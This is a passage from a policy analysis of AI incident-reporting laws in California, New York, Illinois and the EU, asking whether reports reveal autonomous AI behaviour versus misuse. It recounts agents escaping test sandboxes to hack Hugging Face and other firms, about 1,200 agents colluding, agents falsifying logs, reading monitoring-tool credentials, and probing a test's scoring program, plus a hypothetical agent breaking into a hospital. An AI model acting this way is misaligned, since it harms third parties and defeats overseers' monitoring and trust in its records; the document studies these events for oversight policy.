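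The framework's deadlines cannot speed up the reporting of events that the company has not yet noticed. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but two of the incidents, in which models uploaded files to public hosting services, dated from October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI seems to have found them well after they occurred. The public learned of the October upload about eleven months after it happened.

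Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". He hoped the disclosures would inform future regulations. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Researchers could begin to look for patterns in a list that long, but OpenAI chose which cases to include.

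### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Like OpenAI, it had informed the European Commission beforehand, as Foo reported.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) later covered four such incidents. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. UK government testers reported a further case, which they had found by running a model themselves rather than waiting for its developer to report.

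The AI Office did not learn enough from what Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered, and later sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta and Google disclosed incidents later than OpenAI and Anthropic did. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from the others did not mean nothing had happened. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

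Based on disclosures, two companies appeared to have a problem in July and four did by the end of September. Developers that publish first look worst for a while, which gives companies an incentive to wait until their competitors have also disclosed something.

### How much evidence came through mandatory channels

Of the six cases in the table, only the Hugging Face breach was undisputedly reported by a developer to the AI Office under the AI Act. The wiki case would be a second, and Anthropic's briefing might be a third if it was detailed enough to satisfy Article 55. The RubyGems case does not qualify under any interpretation, and too little is public about the Meta and Google cases to tell.

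These numbers are too small and uncertain to turn into a percentage, and the denominator is arbitrary. Adding all 19 of OpenAI's published cases would make the mandatory share look tiny, but most of them may have fallen outside the legal definitions, so the low share would reflect the scope of the laws more than compliance.

Timing is a better measure of what the duty added. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission learned of OpenAI's role at most about a day before the public did. It also heard from Anthropic before the public did, but Anthropic was about to publish anyway. No mandatory report is confirmed to have given a government evidence that the developer was not also about to make public. Such reports could exist, since a confidential report that worked well might leave no public trace.

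Asking for voluntary disclosure did not work well in Washington. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's original RAISE bill, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If OpenAI did report the wiki to the Commission, that would be strong evidence for a legal duty, because the company would have answered an authority that could fine it but not legislators who could only ask.

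Some American officials used powers unrelated to incident reporting. The Next Web reported that fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach. Unlike SB 53, such a demand can stop a company from deleting logs, but officials can make one only once they know about the incident.

### Has California received any reports?

Cal OES does not appear to have acknowledged receiving any report of a critical safety incident from a developer. Mission Local covered the office's August testimony and its later statement on SB 53, and reported no such acknowledgment.

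The true number of reports may be zero. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for a report when the legislature passed it. A law written for rare disasters could easily go a year without a report even if every company complied. There would also be no public reports if companies concealed reportable incidents, or if Cal OES kept their reports confidential.

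Members of the public cannot use a records request to find out which explanation is right. CalMatters (2025) explained that the reports' contents are exempt from disclosure and go instead to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a report on the critical safety incidents that developers and the public have submitted.

Meanwhile, California's legislators got their information by inviting the companies to speak at a hearing in August. The hearing's agenda, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), set aside 50 minutes for Anthropic and OpenAI, then 40 for Cal OES and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that legislators questioned the two developers about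 models that can find software flaws and carry out cyber operations with little human direction. By then the agents' activity on both DseWiki and RubyGems had ended, but the public did not learn of either incident for another three and a half weeks.

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) listed tasks that California still has to complete, including making sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Several of the group had worked on the report that inspired SB 53, and the paper treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law had produced almost no evidence about incidents that was visible outside the state government.

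## Would a report show whether the AI acted on its own or was misused?

Reports in California, New York and Illinois usually would not show this, because the forms have no field for who or what started the harmful act. A report under the EU's Code of Practice could, because the developer must describe the chain of events and, later, the inputs the model received. But a developer could complete every item without stating whether anyone had asked the AI to do what it did.

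### The fields on the state forms

Only one of the four fields on the state forms, the short description, could show whether the AI acted on its own or was misused, and the developer chooses what to put in it. For example, "On 3 May an agent running on our model entered a hospital's network and locked its records" is short, plain and true whether the agent acted on its own or a gang directed it.

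The field on internal use comes closest to answering this question. A "yes" would make it unlikely that an outside customer was responsible, but it wouldn't prove that the model acted on its own, because an employee could have misused it or an intruder could have taken over an employee's account. If the answer is "no", a criminal customer may have misused the model, or an AI agent may have misbehaved while working for an honest customer.

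The gap is in effect national. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard" because frontier developers will operate their models in those states and across the country.

California's legislators had the distinction between misuse and malfunction in mind. The findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's legislators copied most of that sentence into the RAISE Act but left those words out. Neither state included a field for the distinction on its reporting form.

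Under the penalties section of New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, a large developer can still argue that someone or something else may have caused the harm. A developer sued by the attorney general could therefore blame a criminal customer it never mentioned in its incident report.

### How autonomy enters through the definition

Developers still have to think about autonomy when they decide whether some events count as critical safety incidents. One of the four kinds is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Besides the thresholds for casualties and damage, the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to have done one of these things:

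- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The clause on assistance with a weapon mostly describes misuse, because such assistance normally implies a person who wants the weapon. The clause on human oversight concerns whether anyone supervised the act and leaves open who wanted it done, so it can cover misuse as well as autonomous behaviour. For example, if a criminal tells an agent to attack a water company and then goes to bed, the attack fits the clause because nobody is supervising it, even though a person ordered it.

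If he instead stays up and approves every command, the attack has meaningful human supervision, so it falls outside the clause even if it kills sixty people. It may fall outside the whole definition, because it involves none of the listed weapons and the model did what its user wanted. On that reading of the text, the developer would not have to report the attack, which legislators probably did not intend.

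An attorney general could reply that a criminal who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has defeated the developer's control, and that the clause on evasion covers the control of either the developer or the user. But the clause covers evasion by the model, and here the criminal did the evading. If the criminal had relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, the developer could also cite the definition's exclusion of harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute".

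The states do not define "meaningful" oversight either. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people stepped in for only a few decisions. If a campaign like that had caused a catastrophe, the duty to report it might have depended on whether those few decisions counted as meaningful oversight.

A developer must also give the reasons an incident qualifies, and a thorough developer would name the clause that applies. Even then, "the model carried out a cyberattack without human oversight" would describe how the attack was carried out but not whether anyone had ordered it. The other kinds of critical safety incident are just as ambiguous. In each row of this table, the same reason for reporting could describe either a person misusing the AI or the AI acting on its own.

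| Reason for reporting | The model acts on its own | A person is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copying of weights, causing injury | A model copies itself to an outside server | A thief copies the model |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | An agent launches an attack nobody asked for | A terrorist gets expert help with a weapon |
| Loss of control, causing injury | An agent ignores an order to stop | A hacker takes over an agent and locks out its owner |
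| Deception of the developer | A model falsifies a log to finish its task | A user tells a model to hide its work from the developer's monitors |

### What the EU items could reveal

The Code's root cause analysis covers "the inputs used", which can show whether someone ordered the agent to break into a hospital. If the inputs contain only a request to sort invoices, the agent probably broke in on its own. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the Code's full wording on incidents, does not require the developer to decide whether the agent was following an order or acting on its own.

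The Code also doesn't specify where the chain of events should begin. A developer could start with the hospital's unpatched server, or three weeks earlier, when a customer opened an account under a false name. Only the longer version would help with attribution. The Code has an item for the victim of an incident but none for the person using the model. If a developer did include the customer's name, EU data protection law might require the developer to redact it.

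Incident reports under the Code are meant mainly for managing risk. Signatories commit to investigating causes "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". For that purpose, which safeguard failed matters more than who got past it.

Some of the Code's terms cover both kinds of cause. "(Self-)exfiltration" means the transfer of a model's weights "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so a report could use the term for either an escape or a theft. The definition of "insider threats" also covers hostile operations by both people and AI models.

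Yet the Code separates autonomy from misuse in its rules for assessing risks before an incident. Signatories must assess loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, separately from cyber offence, in which a model makes large attacks easier. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's ability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight, as well as the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Signatories therefore already have terms for distinguishing autonomy from misuse, but they do not have to use them in an incident report. The Commission's reporting template covers the same nine items and does not add this requirement.

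### One intrusion with three possible causes

Suppose that in 2027, when all four laws apply, an agent enters a French hospital's network through an unpatched server. It steals an administrator's password and encrypts the patient records. The hospital restores them from backups within a week, but one patient is seriously harmed because an operation is delayed. The agent runs on a frontier model whose developer sells it in Europe and America and has signed the Code. The developer finds the agent's session in its logs.

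The intrusion could have started in any of these ways:

- **An agent acting without instructions.** A billing company asked the agent to reconcile some invoices. The agent could not open the hospital's accounts, so it broke in to get them, and encrypted the records by mistake while copying files.
- **A criminal with a stolen account.** The criminal bought the billing company's login and told the agent to lock the records for ransom.
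- **A state operator.** A foreign intelligence officer opened an account under a false name and told the agent to disrupt the hospital.

The table shows what each report would probably contain.

| | Agent without instructions | Criminal with a stolen account | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do California, New York and Illinois require a report? | Probably, for loss of control causing bodily injury | Probably not | Probably not |
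| State field on internal use | No | No, if the developer reports anyway | No, if the developer reports anyway |
| Does the EU require a report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU chain of events, in the initial report | An agent on the billing company's account entered the network and encrypted records | Could be identical | The same, but on a recently opened account |
| EU inputs, in the later root cause analysis | A request to reconcile invoices | Orders to encrypt the records and demand money | Orders to encrypt the records |
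| EU safeguards that failed, in the later analysis | Those meant to keep an agent to its task | Those meant to detect stolen accounts and refuse attacks | Those meant to refuse attacks |

#### An agent acting without instructions

The reporting duty the states impose depends on the undefined term "loss of control". A regulator would have to accept that an agent is out of control when it abandons its task to break into a hospital, and that it caused an injury when a patient's operation came too late. Both readings are reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether to adopt them. If it reports the incident, it would give the date, cite loss of control causing bodily injury, describe the intrusion in a sentence or two, and answer "no" to the question about internal use.

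In the EU, the serious harm to the patient's health is enough to require a report. Under the Code, the developer would also have to treat the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a shorter reporting deadline than harm to health.

An official who read either report might still not know whether a person was behind the attack. The term "loss of control" would suggest that nobody was, but the state report need not include the request about invoices that supports this. The EU's root cause analysis should include the request, but a stranger could still have hidden an instruction to attack the hospital in one of the invoices. If the developer listed only what the customer typed, a deliberate attack would look like the agent's own decision.

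#### A criminal with a stolen account

None of the state categories fits the criminal's case well, since nobody copied the model's weights, the harm is far below a catastrophe and the model obeyed its user. A regulator would have to stretch the phrase "lost control" a long way to apply it to a developer that didn't control who was using its model. If the developer reported the case anyway, it could fill in the same four fields as for the agent that acted without instructions, changing only the reason.

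The EU would require a report because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system indirectly led to. The developer might object that a competent criminal could have broken in with other tools. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems uses a "but for" test for direct causation, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. The guidance also recognises indirect causation, where the harm is a secondary effect of what the system did. It does not cover the reporting duty for models, but that duty uses the same definition of a serious incident. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act supports this reading because it mentions the "use" of a model as well as its development.

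The initial EU report might not show whether the criminal had used the agent or the agent had acted alone. In both cases the developer would see the billing company's account, the same server and the same encrypted files. Only the inputs would differ, and the developer may leave those for the root cause analysis. Even with the inputs, an official could not tell whether someone at the billing company had lent the criminal the login, or whether the criminal was working for a government.

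#### A state operator

The legal position is the same for the intelligence officer as for the criminal. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the American federal government but not of foreign governments. That exclusion makes no difference here because only one person was injured.

An EU report would give an official little basis for telling the officer from a criminal. The developer can see an account and its instructions, but neither shows who employs the person typing. The lack of a ransom demand would be a weak clue, because a spy can add a ransom note to pass for a criminal. Developers sometimes identify state hackers, as Anthropic did in 2025, but none of the four laws specifically requires a report to include that judgement. A developer that suspected a foreign state could leave it out.

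If a developer reported an attack on this scale to an American state, that would suggest the developer thought it had lost control of the model. Officials could infer very little from the absence of a report, because the developer might have found misuse, missed the event or broken the law by not reporting it. The state laws would probably produce no report of either attack that a person directed, even though those are the cases in which a government most needs to identify that person.

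### When a person sets the goal and the model chooses the means

Many real incidents will involve both a person's decision and a model's. Suppose the intelligence officer had told the agent only to copy patient records, and the agent then encrypted them on its own to cover its tracks. The foreign state would have ordered the espionage but not the sabotage. If the developer reported only "misuse", the foreign government would appear to have ordered an attack on patients, and if it reported only "autonomous behaviour", that government would appear to have had no part in the break-in.

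This version might have to be reported in the states, even though the officer's original plan would not. The agent went beyond what its user wanted and a patient was hurt, so the developer could describe the incident as loss of control. The clause on catastrophic risk also covers evading a user's control, and it does not require the user to be honest.

Ordinary customers can be in a similar position. The Melbourne man whose agent exploited a gym's booking system had asked for a place in a class but had not chosen the method. If he had added "do whatever it takes", he would have been more responsible, though he still would not have ordered a break-in. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had prompted its models to pursue advanced attacks inside a test, and the models chose a real company as a target.

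For attribution, an account of which decisions a person made is therefore more useful than a label of "misused" or "acted on its own". The person may have chosen the goal, the target or the method, and may have let the agent continue after learning what it was doing. In the altered hospital case, the officer chose the goal and the target, and the agent decided to encrypt the records.

Some published classification schemes handle such cases better than others, and Sidhu and colleagues compared several. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, sorts risks by which entity caused them, whether it did so intentionally, and when. This works for a lone criminal or an AI agent that nobody instructed. The officer's case has two responsible entities with different intentions, so a single entry cannot describe it. Its designers made the taxonomy to classify risks,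 although the MIT project now also uses it for incidents.

The OECD's reporting framework is more flexible because a reporter can state whether a factor directly caused the incident or contributed to it. The categories include intentional misuse and human error, and the framework also covers how autonomous the system was. A developer could enter the officer's order as the direct cause of the intrusion and use the other fields to explain that the agent had chosen to encrypt the files. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the framework with a Commission template in which the reporter describes what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

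A carefully designed scheme can still omit whether a person directed the AI. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten cases. They classed a state-sponsored espionage campaign as needing escalation and a misaligned autonomous agent as needing only an alert. Their first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, with a level of confidence attached, but none of the eight covers human direction. Help with a weapon, copied weights and loss of the developer's control all lead straight to escalation. That makes sense for judging urgency, since a dangerous event needs attention whoever caused it, but a government that adopted the whole scheme might still not learn whom to hold responsible.

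### Fields that would separate the causes

Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Several of their questions, which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper, concern how worrying the models' behaviour was:

- How hard was it to escape the sandbox?
- What prompts and incentives did the models have?
- How did their safeguards and tools differ from those of public models?
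- How difficult was it to stop them and undo the harm?

They also asked how OpenAI had detected and contained the breach, how long each step took, and how soon it told those affected. They asked whether earlier incidents should have warned the company and whether its test environment was secure enough. Finally, they asked when OpenAI would resume its tests and with what safeguards, whether any harm was continuing, and what remained uncertain about the models.

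The question on prompts and incentives is the most relevant to who started the attack. The list has no question about a customer's identity, because OpenAI had already disclosed that it was running the models itself. An official investigating the hospital case would need to add one.

Four further fields would do most to separate the causes of the hospital intrusion.

The developer would supply the text the agent received before the break-in and identify the source of each part, such as the developer's standing instructions, the customer's request or a document the agent opened. This would show whether the agent had been given a request about invoices or an order to encrypt records, and whether a stranger had hidden an instruction in an invoice.

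In a field on the degree of human direction, the developer would state who chose the target, how often a person approved or corrected the agent's actions, and whether anyone tried to stop it. The reporting template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues lists the system's level of autonomy, but as part of the system's setup. The criminal and the billing company could have used the same product with the same settings, so the field would have to cover what people did during the incident.

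The safeguards in force can help show whether the user or the model was at fault. Someone who works hard to get past a model's safeguards probably intends to do harm. If the agent attacked the hospital with its normal safeguards on, and its user had not tried to get past them, the model is more likely to be at fault. The Code already calls for reports of "failures or circumventions" of safeguards, but a developer can describe a circumvention without stating whether the user or the model was responsible. Arnold and Llerena also wanted to know whether the models in the breach were "helpful-only", meaning they lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The answer would help officials judge how likely the public version would be to do the same.

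A report should state how confident the reporter is in each answer, and on what basis. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, uses one taxonomy that marks each suspected technical cause as "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues propose the labels "known, estimated or unknown", but their template applies them to dates, numbers of people and economic damage. For causes, the reporter ticks suspected factors, such as "model issue" or "user behaviour", or "unknown". Causes need a confidence label more than dates do, because a mistake about a cause is more likely to affect how one government treats another.

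With these fields, the developer could report that the only request from the billing company's account was to reconcile invoices, and that no instruction in the session mentioned breaking into a network. It could add that nobody sent the agent a message during the intrusion, between 02:10 and 09:40, and that all the normal safeguards were on. It might mark the lack of human direction as estimated, because it had read the full session but had not yet checked every document the agent opened. An official could then ask for those documents.

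### The case against an early label

A developer may know very little when its first report is due, which is within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The logs may be incomplete or take weeks to read. Hugging Face guessed wrong about the model that attacked it. OpenAI had the logs from its side, but still took about five weeks after discovering its role to publish its technical report.

If the form required a choice between "autonomous" and "misuse", some developers would choose wrongly, and officials might act on the mistake. A false report that a foreign state had directed an attack on a hospital could push a government towards retaliation. Arnold and Llerena note that calling an incident deception can turn on a model's "intentions", which are hard to establish even with time. If quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest that developers send a simple notice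 first and a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask. Sidhu and colleagues also want initial reports to cover only suspected causes. They note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so more time would not always produce agreement.

A wrong label would be especially hard to remove in the three states, where amending a report is optional. The EU Code's regular updates would at least give a developer chances to correct it.

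These are good reasons not to force a verdict in the first report, but much weaker reasons to leave out the user's instructions. Once the developer has found the session, it can copy out what the user typed without having to explain why the model acted as it did. In Sidhu and colleagues' template, the reporter already describes what the system did or failed to do without "causal explanations", and gives suspected causes elsewhere. Leaving everything to free text is risky because, as they warn, open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

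An "unknown" option would spare developers from guessing, but it would also give them an easy way to avoid the question. Requiring them to say why they don't know would make the answer more useful. If the developer has not finished reading the session, officials can expect more within days. If its contract with the customer prevents it from storing prompts, it will not have them to hand over, and investigators will have to look for evidence on the customer's computers or the hospital's.

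## Can a government trust what a developer reports?

An incident report is a developer's account of its own failure, so a government should read it as testimony from an interested party. The developer may play down what happened or decide that the event did not need reporting. An honest report can also be wrong, because the developer may have missed part of the event or relied on false records.

### What a developer notices

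OpenAI had evidence of its agents' behaviour for weeks before it understood that evidence. Staff saw signs of the behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the agents' message board. It conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

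Reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, but in a company of thousands of people it is unclear whose knowledge counts. An engineer who sees an agent on the internet may think it is a bug and not tell the lawyer who would recognise it as a reportable event.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned activity inside its own network. Agents had scanned the network, overloaded a server until it failed, and made unusual requests with the server's credentials. Agents that attacked an outside company more quietly might not have triggered an alert at OpenAI. A developer's reports may therefore over-represent agents that disrupt its own systems, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that its agents have behaved well.

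People cannot close this gap by reading the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 logs from the breach, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Even if the logs averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 31 working years to read them all.

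Developers therefore depend on automatic monitoring, which they may not use in every setting. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the tests ran without them. Agents can also attack the monitoring. According to Axios, agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Axios did not report that the agents had tampered with the tool.

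### Who decides whether an event counts

After a developer notices an event, it decides whether the law requires a report. The legal tests leave room for judgement, and the company mostly has reasons to stay silent, because a report can lead to lawsuits, official investigations and bad publicity. If it does not report a borderline case, the authority will probably never learn that there was a decision to review. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it decided against reporting.

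In the American states, the possible fine does little to deter a company from withholding a report. If the company puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, California's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, is a much stronger deterrent for a large company. But the Commission would have to show that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is hardest in borderline cases.

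Companies also have a reason to report, because an event looks worse when outsiders uncover it than when the company announces it. OpenAI found this when researchers published an account of the German wiki incident, which OpenAI had classed as misalignment. This pressure works only where outsiders are likely to discover the event, as they were on a public wiki.

### Records that agents have falsified

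METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the logs it examined. The cases it found were obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A developer that copied such a log into an incident report would unknowingly give the government false evidence.

Records held by someone other than the developer are the best check on its own logs, because an agent hiding its actions would have to alter both. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing their records. An official with only OpenAI's logs could not have made that connection.

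### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, outsiders still knew little about what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had posted thirteen points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let Greenblatt and METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigate, although no law required it to.

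They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits, and published their findings on 26 August. They could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, which was the 18-day limit that Mission Local described. Nearly all the logs they read dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded:

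- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

The agents' earlier conduct in May and their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July were also out of scope.

Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased prototype and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which affects whether the EU's reporting duty applied.

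They also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. News reports and officials had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program would check them. The agents wrongly believed the program would read their logs for signs of cheating.

METR's findings are good evidence that no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face. The test instructions told agents to use one particular software flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Many had received assignments from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions. None of the state reporting forms would have required this evidence.

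METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could not search its systems directly or run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 logs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 logs for the third visit, and METR substantially revised its report. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to publish a less complete account or none at all.

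There was so much text that they also had to give much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It saw no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in the report's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

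The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. Anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate has more reason to avoid offending it than an inspector with legal powers would.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. He said it was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". The agents' behaviour was the more useful subject for attribution, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI had met its duties would need the evidence that the agreement excluded.

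### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

California law gives developers some reason to be truthful. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Only large developers can be fined, and the maximum is the same as for a missed report. New York's attorney general can also seek penalties from large developers for false statements.

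California's ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects a company whose early account turns out to be mistaken, but it also makes a deliberate falsehood hard to prove while the facts are uncertain. The ban is also tied to catastrophic risk, so a developer that falsely blamed a customer for an attack by its own agent could argue that the statement concerned blame for one event and not catastrophic risk.

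Omissions are even harder to punish than false statements. SB 53 does not require a report to state whether a person directed the AI, so a developer that leaves this out has made no false statement. A prosecutor could argue that the omission made the description misleading, but the law requires only a short description.

Employees could reveal what a developer's report omits. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from disclosing dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such disclosures and give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

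Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. The law protects only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who investigated the package server would probably qualify, but a researcher who happened to see agents posting messages during a training run might not.

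The narrow reporting duty also limits what whistleblowers can safely disclose. If a breach falls below the threshold, the company breaks no reporting rule by keeping quiet, and an employee who reveals it must rely for protection on a reasonable belief about catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law might still protect an employee who reported another offence, such as computer intrusion, to the authorities.

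Illinois protects whistleblowers too, but New York's final law does not. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki did so anonymously. Leaks like that can alert a government to an incident, but officials cannot easily question a source they can't identify.

According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems. These companies may notice an agent misbehaving before the developer does. The whistleblower tool may attract fewer tips about American developers, because employees in San Francisco could find it hard to use European protections against retaliation.

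### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check a developer's account by asking for the evidence behind it. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. The request must state its purpose, specify what the provider has to supply and set a deadline. If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

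These powers could fill some of the gaps in METR's investigation. The AI Office could ask when each team at OpenAI learned of the agents' activity. If it obtained access to the prototype, its experts could repeat the test to see whether the behaviour recurred. However, OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model falls outside the Act. The outcome of the dispute over the research exemption would then determine both whether OpenAI had to report and what evidence the AI Office could get.

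The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, wrote that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. The requests showed that the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready, after a year of very cooperative supervision. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents.

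Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny. Good answers on monitoring would help officials judge a developer's future reports by showing which kinds of event the developer was likely to miss.

The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report dating these requests to October. They were probably a second round, after the general questions in August.

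Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, but the Commission has not publicly explained what was missing. Its later questions suggest some of what was missing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and wanted to know whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A company writing for the general public has little reason to break down the victims by country, but a European regulator would need that information.

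A misleading reply to a formal request also carries a specific fine that a misleading blog post or informal briefing does not. Even if OpenAI had nothing new to add, repeating its account in a formal reply would therefore make the account more trustworthy.

The process is slow. On 4 December, nearly five months after the breach of Hugging Face, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. That pace is reasonable for deciding whether to fine a company, but far too slow for identifying an intruder in a hospital's network.

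The investigations may concern risk assessment rather than incident reporting. Stanciuc wrote that the breaches could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. If the Commission investigated on that basis, it could gather evidence about an incident without first proving that the developer had a duty to report it.

### What state attorneys general asked for

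On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). None of their states had a reporting law for frontier developers. They relied instead on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they said the company might have violated.

In the letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material and warned that courts could penalise the company if it did not. The categories included internal investigations, earlier intrusions by its models, and staff concerns about test safeguards. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the breach.

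The letter had to base its case on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's publications and on news stories, so it repeated the claim that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key. METR corrected that claim three weeks later.

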